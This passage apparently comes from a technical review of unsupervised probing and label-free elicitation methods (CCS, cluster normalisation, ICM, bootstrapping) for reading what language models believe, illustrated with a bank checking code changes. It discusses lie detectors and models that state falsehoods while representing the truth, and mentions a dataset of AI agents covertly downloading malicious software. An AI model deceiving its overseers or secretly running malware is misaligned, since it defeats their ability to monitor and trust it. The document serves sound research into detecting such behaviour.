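$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

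Burns and colleagues also rescaled the numbers, which mattered less. A linear probe $p$ then turns each list into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would accept a useless probe that returned 0.5 for everything. The other term prevents this, because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. After training, the probe's answer to the question is the average of its two opinions:

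$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-)\big]$$

Say the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text for some change and 0.2 to the "No" text. The bracket is $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$, which contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and the other term contributes $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so the loss is 0.05. The answer is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85$, which counts as "Yes". A probe that gave 0.5 to both texts would have a loss of 0.25.

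The loss doesn't settle which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gave 1 to every false text and 0 to every true one would still have the lowest possible loss. Burns and colleagues tried both readings against the answer key and kept the better one, so a CCS probe can't score below 50% in their evaluation. They also described a way to identify the false end without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B at opposite ends, one of them must be false, so "A and B" must be false, and the end where the probe puts this combined statement is the false end. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions in a similar way to make CCS fully unsupervised. The bank could more easily tell the ends apart using a few changes its engineers have checked, though this helps only if the probe has found soundness.

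Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler variant without the consistency loss. For each pair, it subtracts one list of activations from the other. It then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, known as the top principal component, and sorts the questions by whether their differences are positive or negative along it. The two texts in a pair are nearly identical except that one is true and the other false, so the difference between their activations should mainly reflect truth.

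### The results of 2022

The experiments covered six language models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. The averages exclude one model because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, four percentage points more than the models' own outputs after the correction for bias. Its accuracy also varied about half as much as theirs with the wording of the prompt. The principal-component variant reached 70.1%.

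Probes trained on one kind of question also tended to work on others. Those trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so it is unlikely that they relied only on a quirk of the reviews. However, accuracy was only about 62% for GPT-J, the one model in the study with the decoder-only design used in the GPT and Llama families.

In the experiment closest to the bank's problem, Burns and colleagues tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting each prompt with a series of absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this case, the activations seemed to hold the right answer even when the outputs were wrong.

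The test hardly changed the outputs of the other five models, so it can't show much about whether CCS is robust, as Huben (2022) pointed out in *My reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have been reacting to an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

The four-point advantage also can't establish that the model knows the truth in some cases where it states something false. It is a difference between two averages, and the probe and the outputs may just make different mistakes. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk about such gaps, describes the temptation to conclude that when a probe scores 75% and the outputs score 70%, the model knows the truth in the remaining 5% of cases and states something false. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, thought the research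 direction was promising but that people had got carried away with the results.

### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues were among those excited about CCS, and they spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector on top of it. In December 2023 they published two theorems and a set of experiments to explain why they had given up on it.

The simpler theorem takes only a few lines. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. For the bank, $h$ could be 1 when a change is longer than a hundred lines and 0 otherwise. Now define a probe by $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The two parts of the loss are

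$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = [h - h]^2 = 0$$

$$\min(h,\, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

where the second line holds because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is zero. The probe's answer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[h + 1 - (1 - h)\big] = h$$

So this probe has the lowest possible loss, even though its answer to "Is the change sound?" depends only on whether the change is long. It is consistent because it accepts "Yes" and rejects "No" for every long change and does the reverse for every short one. Requiring consistency between an answer and its negation does not restrict what the answer is about.

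A trained probe's outputs never reach exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a further theorem that covers imperfect probes. They first had to fix a small asymmetry in the loss. The confidence term is small only when one of the two probabilities is near 0, so the pair 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05, while its mirror image, 0.1 and 0.8, has a loss of 0.02. Taking the minimum over $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ gives both pairs a loss of 0.02.

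With this corrected loss, any probe $p$ can be changed to match any way $g$ of sorting the questions into yes and no, without changing the loss on any question. Wherever $p$ disagrees with $g$, the new probe replaces both of $p$'s outputs with one minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. If the bank trained a probe that tracked soundness, there would be other probes with the same loss that tracked the length of the change, the team that wrote it, or the result of a coin toss.

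Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems prove only that these probes exist as mathematical functions. A linear probe can compute something only if the activations represent it in a suitable form, and even then training may not find it. For example, there is no reason to expect the activations to represent a coin toss the model never saw. The theorems show that logical consistency alone does not identify knowledge, but it takes experiments to find out whether truth is still the feature that training tends to find.

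### Random words and a reviewer called Alice

Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion) and a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions. For each method, they trained 50 probes from different random starting points, once with ordinary prompts and once with prompts that contained a distraction. The probes they trained with labels worked well throughout.

They began with film reviews that the probe should classify as positive or negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. With the ordinary prompts, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews accurately from Chinchilla's activations. With the added words, their accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The principal-component method and k-means, a standard way of splitting data into groups, sorted the prompts by the random word instead. Results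 varied among the CCS probes, but a substantial number separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

Adding the word "Banana" to a prompt is artificial, so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies, then gave her opinion of the film, again chosen at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but were bad at predicting whether the review itself was positive. The instruction-tuned model was more resistant, and Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion about five times to get a similar effect. This is mildly reassuring, because the models people use have usually been instruction-tuned.

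In another experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and half of the texts were about companies. The prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and included worked examples in which she answered correctly except when the topic was a company. It then presented a new text without Alice's opinion. Almost half of the CCS probes performed well on other topics but gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would have. The rest gave the right answer. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so the bank could train two on the same data and get opposite answers about the same payment rewrite. The principal-component method and k-means were less affected, and the instruction-tuned model resisted this prompt too.

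The probes were also sensitive to wording that nobody had designed as a distraction. On questions that exploit common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods did better with Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) reports a similar experiment with Mistral-7B and a different set of questions. The instruction raised the principal-component method's score from 66% to 79%, while a probe trained with labels scored 81% with or without it. These results count against the explanation that the instruction made the model consider the questions more carefully and so gave the probes more to find. The information was equally available in both cases, but the wording changed how prominent it was. Without labels, the bank would have no way of knowing which wording to trust.

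Farquhar and colleagues also checked how much the consistency loss contributes. CCS and the principal-component method agreed with each other more often than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would. On Chinchilla, k-means did about as well as CCS and varied less from run to run. These simpler methods ignore logical consistency, so most of CCS's success probably comes from building the contrast pairs and looking for what differs most between their halves.

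Farquhar and colleagues recommend such experiments as sanity checks for any future method. The researcher adds a distraction and measures how well the probe predicts both the distraction and the truth. The bank could measure the first without an answer key, because it would know which word it had added to each change. A probe that sorted the changes by the added word would be unfit for use, but a probe that ignored the word could still be tracking something other than the truth.

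### Why subtracting the averages leaves the distraction in

A CCS probe can find "Banana", which may seem odd. Both texts in a pair end with the same random word, so a probe that detected it would give them the same number, and the consistency term would heavily penalise that. CCS also subtracts the averages to remove irrelevant features of the text.

The probe overcomes both obstacles by combining two features. For example, the model might have a direction in its activations whose value is +1 when a text says "positive" and ends in "Banana", or says "negative" and ends in "Shed", and −1 in the other two cases.

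| Random word | Reading for the "positive" text | Reading for the "negative" text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Within each pair the two readings are opposite, as the loss requires. Half of the "positive" texts have +1 and half have −1, and the same is true of the "negative" texts, so both averages are zero and subtracting them changes nothing. The differences in the last column separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

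This combination is called an exclusive or, or XOR. Laurito and colleagues cite evidence from Marks (2024), *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, that language models do represent XORs of this kind, which is surprising. One explanation Marks considers is that these directions arise by accident from other computations that the model needs. If that happens for most features, just twenty basic features could combine to give over a million candidates.

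Changing the subtraction to remove every XOR would not help, because it would also remove truth, which is itself an XOR in a contrast pair. The text "the sentiment of this review is positive" is true when the review is positive, and its counterpart, ending in "negative", is true when the review is negative. Replacing "Banana" with "positive review" in the table turns it into a table for truth.

The same reasoning casts some doubt on the experiment in which Alice gives an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only have detected whether the word Alice used matched the one at the end of the prompt. The experiment does show that the probe failed to find the truth, but it is much less clear that the probe found a representation of what Alice believes.

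Laurito and colleagues offer a neat explanation of why CCS behaves so much like the principal-component method. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the readings of the two texts in a pair along some direction, after the subtraction has made both average zero. The variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The squares are large when the readings are far from zero, which the confidence term rewards. The last part adds to the total when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which the consistency term rewards. The differences therefore tend to vary a lot along a direction that satisfies the CCS loss, and the principal-component method searches for directions with this property. Both methods tend to find salient features, whether or not those features are related to knowledge.

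### Cluster normalisation

This analysis also suggested a remedy. Suppose the bank could first separate the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts and subtract the averages within each group. All the "positive" texts in the "Banana" group have a reading of +1, so their average is +1, and subtracting it leaves zero, which removes the distraction.

Laurito and colleagues do this without knowing the distraction in advance, using a method they call cluster normalisation. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair, which keeps what the texts share, such as the random word, and should cancel what distinguishes them, including which one is true. They then cluster the pairs by these averages, normalise the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each cluster, and train the probe as before.

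Their main results for Mistral-7B, as accuracy on film reviews, were:

| Distraction | Method | Original normalisation | Cluster normalisation | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

This is an improvement, but the results are still far below the labelled probe's. When Alice gave an opinion, the principal-component method barely improved, and CCS did worse with the new method in Phi-2, one of the six models tested.

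Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice on three smaller models. Mistral's own accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39% when the prompt described Alice's habits, so its outputs largely followed Alice. But most CCS probes stayed accurate even with the original normalisation, and the principal-component method got every company text right. These results are much closer to what Burns and colleagues had hoped for than those of the test with the absurd answers. Laurito and colleagues suspect that model size explains the difference, because Chinchilla is ten times as large as Mistral and may represent Alice's opinion more distinctly. If so, the problem could get worse as models become more capable.

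Cluster normalisation could help the bank remove the influence of length, programming language or the team that wrote a change, as long as these are prominent enough to form clusters. But if a cluster contains only sound changes, every "Yes" text in it is true, so subtracting the average removes soundness too. The experiments used equal numbers of each answer, but nearly all of the bank's changes are sound, so even the original subtraction could remove much of what the bank is looking for.

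### What other people believe

Farquhar and colleagues think that better methods will overcome distractions like "Banana" but still face a harder problem. A model trained to predict human text can predict it better by representing what different people believe, such as members of a political party, followers of a superstition or a particular celebrity. Each of these people is roughly consistent. For example, anyone who thinks a change is sound also thinks it isn't unsound. A search for consistent answers therefore can't distinguish the model's own view from the view of somebody it represents.

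In the bank's case, the model might represent what the programmer who wrote the payment code believes, what a hurried reviewer would conclude, and what follows if the tests are right. All three would be "sound". This is the same problem as the vault's two reporters, with many more candidates.

Farquhar and colleagues reject the hope in Burns's companion post that a model would have few truth-like features, because features for other people's beliefs would be useful to a model and networks can represent many features. They also cite Roger, who built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. Even a few candidates would be hard to check, because a fact that people can verify separates only the candidates that disagree about it. A capable model might also represent an agent almost identical to itself but wrong about one point, since imagining that one is mistaken is a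 useful way to reason. An ordinary answer key would not distinguish that agent's beliefs from the model's own.

The direct evidence for this objection is rather thin. The DeepMind researchers tried to show that CCS can recover other people's beliefs, using statements that implied a political stance associated with some mistaken belief, but they got inconsistent and inaccurate probes. Most of them still thought their hypothesis was 90% to 95% likely to be right, which means that they relied mainly on the argument. The quirky models of Mallen and colleagues are some evidence against the objection, since they still represented the right answer while giving Bob's wrong one. But Bob's mistakes followed a simple rule, and a model's representation of what a competent but mistaken engineer believes would be much easier to confuse with the truth.

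Some models may also have no view of their own. A model that has only learned to continue human text may represent many people's views without any of them being its own. That would be acceptable to the bank if it could find the most accurate of these views, but it would have to do so on payment code that nobody can check.

### Whether probes find beliefs at all

Several months before Farquhar and colleagues, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised related doubts in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They tested CCS on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters, using very simple contrast pairs such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes achieved a tiny loss, around 0.01 or less, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. The probes had learned to spot the word "not". In two of the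 three layers, they gave an average of at least 0.97 to sentences without a negation and less than 0.04 to sentences with one.

These probes were small neural networks, which are more flexible than the linear probes Burns and colleagues mainly used. In the 2024 journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann clarify that subtracting the averages did stop linear probes from detecting the negation. But the linear probes still found low-loss directions unrelated to truth, so the correction changes the explanation for the probes' failure more than the conclusion that they fail.

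Training with labels didn't solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained supervised probes on thousands of plain true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. These probes scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts they had not seen, but only 37% to 41% on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. After further training that included the original facts and negated statements about companies, they still reached only 53% to 60% on the negated facts. The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones. So the experiment gives the bank no particular reason to prefer labels.

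Their conceptual argument leads to much the same place as the theorems of Farquhar and colleagues, but with an example that is harder to dismiss than a random word. Let $P(x)$ mean that people commonly believe $x$. For any statement $x$,

$$\Pr(x \land P(x)) + \Pr(\lnot x \lor \lnot P(x)) = 1$$

The left-hand side adds the probability that $x$ is true and commonly believed to the probability that it is false or not commonly believed. One of these must hold, so a probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" could be perfectly consistent. Like a probe that reads what a chemist would say, it would be wrong only on truths that aren't commonly believed.

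Levinstein and Herrmann also warn against treating the probe's output as a degree of belief. Suppose the model is unsure about the payment code, and an accurate output would be 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.4 for "No". The loss for this pair is 0.16. If the probe instead outputs 0.99 and 0.01, the loss falls to 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extreme outputs however unsure the model is. At best, a CCS probe could tell the bank which answer the model thinks is more likely.

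Even an accurate probe may not be detecting what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices well by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is reliably wrong. The forecasts use only information from the uncle, but he doesn't believe them, since he buys shares based on his original predictions. CCS doesn't test any of the three conditions for representation that Levinstein and Herrmann borrow from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For a pattern of activations to represent something, the pattern must carry information about it, the model must use the pattern, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

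Levinstein and Herrmann think language models may well need something like beliefs to predict text, and regard this as a question for experiments. Experiments since then have not been much more conclusive. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When the prompt encouraged lying, all four worked better on more capable models. But on 13 models in which the researchers had trained and verified hidden beliefs, every detector based on activations or output probabilities became much less accurate. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

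### Stricter conditions than negation

One natural response is to add logical constraints, such as requiring a probe to accept "A and B" exactly when it accepts both A and B. This would rule out the "Banana" probe, because its answer to the combined statement would depend on the random word that followed. It would not rule out a probe that tracks Alice's opinions if those opinions are logically consistent. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even requiring a probe to obey all the laws of probability would rule out some alternatives but not come close to isolating truth.

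Stricter consistency conditions might still help if a model's own beliefs were more coherent than those it attributes to other people, since people often contradict themselves. But the DeepMind researchers doubt that capable models have fully coherent beliefs, because working out everything their beliefs imply would take an impractical amount of computation. A very strict test might therefore reject the model's own beliefs as well as those it attributes to others.

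Another response is to search for a property other than consistency. Varma's talk suggested using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts carry out its computations, to check whether models represent truth with a different structure from other features. If a model stored its own beliefs differently from Alice's, a method could search for that difference directly. The DeepMind researchers considered this moderately plausible but had not found a way to do it.

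A poll of five of the six researchers put the probability that CCS would not directly help make AI systems safe at more than 95%, and the same probability for unsupervised consistency-based methods in general at about 70%. These are only the judgements of a few people, but they had worked closely with the method and had wanted it to succeed. The lower figure seems about right to me. The theorems show that consistency under negation does not identify knowledge, and the experiments show that this failure happens in practice, but neither rules out a method that checks how a model's answers to many different questions support one another.

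## Letting a model label its own data by coherence

If the bank's model gave verdicts on a thousand code changes, each verdict could be evidence about the others. A model that calls one change faulty because it sends a message twice should probably call a similar change faulty too. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method based on this idea, called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). ICM searches for a set of labels that a model can easily predict from one another and that break no simple logical rule. The researchers then train the model on these labels as if people had supplied them.

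ICM uses only the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers, not the model's activations. It produces answers rather than reasons, so at most the bank would get the model's best judgement of whether the payment code is sound.

### Predicting each label from the others

Let $D$ be a set of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. To score one label, ICM puts all the other examples and their labels into the prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to this one. It does the same for every label and adds up the logarithms:

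$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_{i} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Wen and colleagues call this sum mutual predictability. It is high when a single idea explains all the labels. Unfortunately, it can also be high when every label is "True", so ICM subtracts the number of contradictions $\mathcal{I}(D)$:

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts and usually starts at 50. The logical rules are simple. For example, two different answers to the same sum can't both be right, and if response A is better than response B, B isn't better than A.

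The example below uses the claims 7 × 8 = 56, 7 × 8 = 54 and 6 × 9 = 54, with invented probabilities. A contradiction counts twice because the sum covers each pair in both orders.

| Labels, in order | Probability of each label given the other two | $\mathcal{P}(D)$ | $\mathcal{I}(D)$ | $U(D)$ with $\alpha = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True | 0.9 | −0.32 | 0 | −15.8 |
| True, True, True | 0.9 | −0.32 | 2 | −17.8 |
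| False, True, False | 0.4 | −2.75 | 0 | −137.4 |

The correct labels win. Labelling everything "True" is just as predictable but gives one sum two answers. The reversed labels break no rule, but they score badly because the model expects the word "True" to go with correct sums. This saves ICM from a problem that CCS has, which is not knowing which end of its scale means "true". (Labelling everything "False" would break no rule either, so only a low probability for "False" on 7 × 8 = 56 counts against it.)

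Three claims have only eight possible combinations of labels, so all of them can be tried. A thousand claims have $2^{1000}$, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the current labels. If this creates a contradiction, ICM tries the permitted combinations of labels for the conflicting pair and keeps the one with the best score.

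The new labels stay if they raise $U(D)$. If they change it by a negative amount $\Delta$, they stay with probability

$$e^{\Delta/T}$$

where $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. The search can therefore wander early on and correct a bad start. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all eight starting labels wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

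### Results against human labels

The main experiments used pretrained Llama 3 models that had not been trained as assistants. The tasks were to judge whether a solution to a school maths problem was correct (GSM8K), whether an answer to a question about a common misconception was true (TruthfulQA), and which of two responses was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). Each model trained on ICM's labels for 2,000 to 2,600 examples and then judged new ones.

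| Task | Model's own answers, no training | CCS | Training on ICM labels | Training on human-supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdsourced labels) |

Wen and colleagues at first thought these results were too good to be true, so they reran the experiment on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code and a different model. The Alpaca result is a little less dramatic than it looks, because the test answers are majority votes among four people, while each training label came from one person. ICM was therefore better than individual judgements at predicting what most people would say.

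In the experiment most relevant to the bank, the task was to pick which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. Five annotators reached about 60% accuracy on the test pairs and 53.8% on the training pairs, where guessing would give 50%. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on the correct answers, taken from the bloggers' self-reported genders. So a method without labels elicited an ability that the annotators' labels would have hidden. The case for unsupervised methods rests on situations like this, although nobody has the correct answer on file for the payment code.

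Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They pretended to prefer any poem that mentions the sun, generated pairs in which only one poem did, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem singles out the sun. Similarly, if the bank had an unusual rule about what makes payment code acceptable, ICM couldn't discover it. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, adds that people still have to describe the task, and that the method doesn't work with long inputs because many examples must fit into one prompt, where even a single forty-thousand-line rewrite might not fit.

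A later variant avoids the length limit by training the model on most of the labels and having it predict the rest. Wen and colleagues used this variant to label 5,000 pairs of responses, then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet to produce the kind of response the labels favoured. Overall, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. The method would probably also do worse than human labels on code review, at least for changes that engineers can judge.

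### Coherent labels for other people's opinions

Coherent labels can still be false. The bank's model could label every long change "True" and every short one "False", and each label would be easy to predict from the rest. As with CCS, this labelling would be logically consistent. The search avoids it only if the model associates "True" with soundness more strongly than with length.

Coherence seems to make labels more useful than their accuracy alone would explain. Wen and colleagues took sets of correct labels and changed some at random until they matched the accuracy of ICM's labels. Models did clearly worse with these labels than with ICM's, so ICM's mistakes are less harmful than random ones. This is probably because ICM's labels all follow one idea that the model already has, even where that idea differs from the truth.

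That idea need not be truth. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to work out how particular groups, such as people in Turkey or supporters of the US Republican party, would answer opinion surveys. A model predicted the groups' answers about as well when given examples with ICM's labels as when given examples with the groups' real answers (71.7% against 71.2% on an international survey, and 81.9% against 81.0% on an American one). Labels that were equally accurate but less coherent gave results about eight points lower on both surveys.

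A search for consistent answers can find somebody else's beliefs instead of the model's. Farquhar and colleagues had supported this objection mostly by argument, and this result is better evidence for it. Here the researchers wanted those beliefs and named the group in the prompt. In the bank's case, a model might settle on a typical reviewer's beliefs without anyone asking for them.

A few labels can help a lot when the model knows little about a group. For Nigeria, where ICM did worst, Mahbub and colleagues obtained the real answers to four questions and reran the search with those answers fixed. Accuracy reached 70% when they chose the questions on which ICM was least certain, compared with 42% when they chose at random. The bank could likewise have its engineers label the changes on which the search is least certain, provided the engineers can judge them.

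Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of when such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability,

$$\chi = \sum_{n} \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

where each answer $a_n$ is predicted from the ones before it. (ICM predicts each label from all the others, which is closely related but not identical.) With the sign reversed, $\chi$ is roughly the number of bits needed to write the answers down, so coherent answers are ones that the model can describe briefly. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy that is highest when the model's probabilities are closest to those of the process that produced the correct answers. They are careful to add that having the best lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice.

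The theory helps explain ICM's success on school maths, since the training text contains a lot of correct maths. It gives less reason to expect ICM to find faults that programmers rarely notice, because text by programmers who miss a fault would teach the model to call faulty code sound.

Qiu and colleagues got a more hopeful result in one preliminary experiment. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, and deliberately wrong ones meant to convince. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to follow the maths, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it considered them one at a time. But considering the solutions together raised the probabilities of the honest ones more. This suggests that checking many answers against one another can reveal something that inspecting each one separately misses. However, a capable model could presumably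 make its false answers agree too.

### Simpler methods that do almost as well

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested which components of ICM mattered. It found that much simpler methods performed nearly as well as training on correct labels, at least with the small training sets that Wen and colleagues had used.

In bootstrapping, one of these methods, the model first answers every question with no examples in the prompt. The researchers then put eight of the questions in a prompt with the model's own answers and have it answer everything again. The new answers become examples in a longer prompt for another round. The method doesn't measure how well the labels predict one another, although repeated rounds may improve this indirectly.

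The labels in the prompt hardly mattered on Alpaca, where a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its score with prompts full of correct labels. They mattered more on GSM8K, where the model reached about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones, though two rounds of bootstrapping closed most of that gap. Another simple method was to train on the model's first answers after removing contradictions, for example by marking only its most confident answer to each problem as true. This almost matched training on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA.

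Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They could see the drop only because they had the correct labels, and they point out that a user without them wouldn't know when to stop. Qiu and colleagues ran into a milder form of this when they applied their own search to maths problems. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over forty rounds. The best round in each run averaged 46%, but choosing that round requires an answer key.

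Shrivastava and colleagues think leaked label information may explain some of ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA. The rules about which answers could share a label came from the correct labels, so they included the information that, for example, a group of answers were either all true or all false. If one answer was obviously false, the program could then label the whole group false.

The simpler methods are also faster. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end chips, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. In the LessWrong discussion of *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a researcher who mentored the follow-up work said they had become more sceptical that mutual predictability explains ICM's success.

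So the strong results of 2025 may be due more to the tasks than to the algorithm. If random labels are enough to elicit good answers, the model must already be close to giving them. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried the simple methods with ten times as much data. The methods stopped improving, and some fell to near chance, while training on correct labels gained about ten points. The researchers did not test ICM at that scale.

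### When something else stands out more than truth

The benchmarks above are unusually easy for label-free methods because truth is generally the most prominent difference between the answers, about half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time.

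They compared bootstrapping, CCS and the principal-component method with a probe trained on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They did not test ICM itself, but used bootstrapping in its place because it gives labels of similar accuracy with far less compute. They also tried two ways to improve the results. First, they trained a single probe on the CCS loss for hard questions and on labels for easy ones, hoping the labels would steer it away from irrelevant features. Second, they combined 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least some tracked truth.

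A combination of probes needs weights. In one version, each probe joins the group as it is if it agrees with the group on more than half the examples, and with its answers reversed if it doesn't. Another version gives probe $i$ a weight proportional to

$$e^{(\mathrm{AUROC}_i - 0.5)/0.1}$$

where $\mathrm{AUROC}_i$ is its score on the easy labelled statements. A probe that scores 0.9 there gets about 55 times the weight of one that is only guessing.

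When people cannot judge the answers, they also can't tell whether a method tracks the truth or something that usually goes with it. The first test addresses this problem. Each prompt contained two solutions to a maths question, one of them correct, and a line reporting a professor's answer, which matched one of the solutions at random. This line lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one of the solutions mostly changed accuracy by less than five points, and an unusual tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowers accuracy more because it is more salient to the model. The cluster normalisation of Laurito and colleagues did not help noticeably.

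The professor resembles the reviewer called Alice in the experiments on CCS, but the new tests also covered methods that use labels, and some of the distractions were already in the data. One dataset consists of statements by politicians and others, rated by fact-checkers. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, most methods gave labels that matched its political leaning more closely than its accuracy. Only the combinations of principal components avoided this. On another dataset, of online comments, the prompt asked which ones were sexually explicit, but the labels from most methods matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness. Bootstrapping was the exception.

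A different method worked each time, which is discouraging because the bank would have to know which distraction it faced before it could choose a method. The report that the tests passed is an obvious candidate for the distraction in the case of its payment code, and it is probably at least as prominent in the prompt as a professor's opinion.

### Training sets with few failures

Another test covers failures too rare to collect. The subtraction of averages before CCS is meant to remove the effect of the word "Yes". When nearly every training example is sound, as with the bank's past changes, it should also remove much of the information about truth.

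Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. With only incorrect solutions, CCS and the principal-component method did at least as well as with a balanced set. This is surprising because the argument about subtraction applies equally to a set in which everything is false. With only correct solutions, both methods did much worse, as expected. The methods therefore held up only under the kind of imbalance that the bank doesn't have.

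A more realistic dataset, Ctrl-Z, contains sequences of ten commands from an AI agent working on a computer. Some agents were doing only their assigned task, and others were also trying to download and run malicious software. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and the methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones. When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, no method that learned from it exceeded an AUROC of 0.75.

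The probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger did much better, with an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. It never saw the commands during training, so their imbalance couldn't affect it. But on the 8-billion-parameter model, this kind of probe reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data.

This is one of the better arguments for easy labels, since they produced the best result on the most realistic task, but it rests on one dataset and two models. The safe and malicious sequences also differed in ways unrelated to safety. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, and a probe might pick up some of that difference. The easy-to-hard probe failed on the smaller model, so the bank would need some labelled attacks to find out whether its own model was like the larger one.

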